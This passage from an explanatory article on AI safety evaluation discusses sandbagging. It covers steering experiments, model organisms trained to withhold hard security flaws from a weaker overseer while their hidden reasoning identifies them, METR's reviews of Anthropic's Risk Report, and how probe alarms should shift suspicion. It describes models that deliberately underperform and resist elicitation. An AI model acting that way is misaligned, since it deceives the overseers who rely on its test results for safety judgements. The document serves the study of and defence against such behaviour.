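Steering with some features related to sandbagging or being tested recovered about as much performance as steering with features for expertise and truthfulness, and more than steering with most unrelated features. But a feature for Japanese emoticons also worked, and nobody could explain why. Features for accuracy and for doing one's best had no significant effect at any strength tried. Steering may have worked only by disrupting the instruction to fail. Random noise also did this in earlier studies, apparently more effectively than steering. The recovery figures leave out gibberish answers, and including them would change the results. The simplest intervention, a sentence telling the model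 that it was in real use and not in a test, was also effective, but it probably wouldn't fool a model that was more suspicious of its instructions.

### Sturdier test models

If a model gives up its secret after one correct example, a method that extracts the secret has not passed a hard test. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, therefore trained models that hold out longer. (A model organism is a model that researchers build to have a particular fault so that they can study it.)

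The task was to find the security flaw in a piece of code. The original model found about 71 per cent of the hard flaws and a weaker model, standing in for a human overseer, about 8 per cent. On easy flaws the figures were 98 and 91. The researchers trained the stronger model to report the easy flaws and withhold the hard ones, which the overseer was unlikely to find without help. They then trained it to resist repeated questioning and further training. They measured three properties:

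- **Selectivity** is the share of easy flaws that the model reports minus the share of hard ones.
- **Robustness** is 1 minus the average share of hard flaws that it reports under various elicitation methods.
- **Retention** is the share of hard cases in which its reasoning, which the overseer cannot see, identifies the flaw.

Unless we know the model retained the capability, a failed attempt to elicit it is uninformative, because there might be nothing left to elicit. A model that identified the flaw in the code while reasoning and then called the code secure clearly had the knowledge.

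The strongest of these models kept the other two properties and was much more robust than earlier ones, resisting prompting well and further training in part. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the success of training in the auditing game. That success also depended on a stronger model writing the correct solution. Finke and colleagues mostly give their overseer a harder job, in which the training material comes from a model that can't solve the hard cases. Anyone testing the world's most capable model on work that people can't readily check would be in much the same position.

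### What safety judgements rest on

Developers have to make these judgements about real models, which have no trigger that unlocks their full ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at acting without being noticed. One limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

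Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

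METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which Anthropic could have stopped METR from discussing in public. Even so, its reasoning makes it very important to establish whether a model really lacks a dangerous capability. If weak capabilities are the main reason to expect no catastrophe, much of the reassurance is lost when a test underestimates them. That error would be most likely in the case that matters, where a misaligned model detects the test and deliberately underperforms.

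METR's reviews of another risk, that AI will automate research and development, show how quickly such a judgement can become outdated. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought that Anthropic's own evidence did not establish this. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. By November, after a review with much more access, METR still judged the risk from the models of mid-July low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

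The lack of public reports is useful evidence because many users try things that testers don't think of, which enlarges *E*. But this evidence is available only after release, and users who get the model to do something dangerous have little reason to report it.

### When internal evidence is worth having

Internal evidence can give a tester a reason to look again at a low score. How strong a reason depends on how often the same signal appears in harmless models. Suppose that 5 per cent of models sandbag, and that a probe raises an alarm on 80 per cent of those and on 40 per cent of the rest. After an alarm, the probability of sandbagging is

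$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.4} \approx 9.5\%$$

With no alarm, it falls to about 1.7 per cent. These rates are invented, and the auditing games were far too small to estimate real ones. With rates like these, an alarm would be a poor basis for accusing a model of deceit but a good reason to spend another day on elicitation, especially if the capability could do great harm.

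Testers can also use an alarm to decide where to spend that day. The blue team had elevated probe scores for Cedar from many tests when it called the model safe. If it had treated those scores as a reason to doubt the transcripts, it could have trained Cedar first, and training on one worked example was enough to expose the model.

A more direct signal would be a probe that reads the correct answer from a model's activations while the model gives a wrong one. The tester would have to check that the probe itself had not learned the subject, by testing it on new questions and running the same procedure on a model known to lack the knowledge. If the model does encode the answer, its low score does not show that the knowledge is missing, but the tester would still need to get the model to use it. Carrying out chemistry work also takes much more than knowing the right answer to a question about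 it, so even a successful probe may reveal only part of a dangerous capability.
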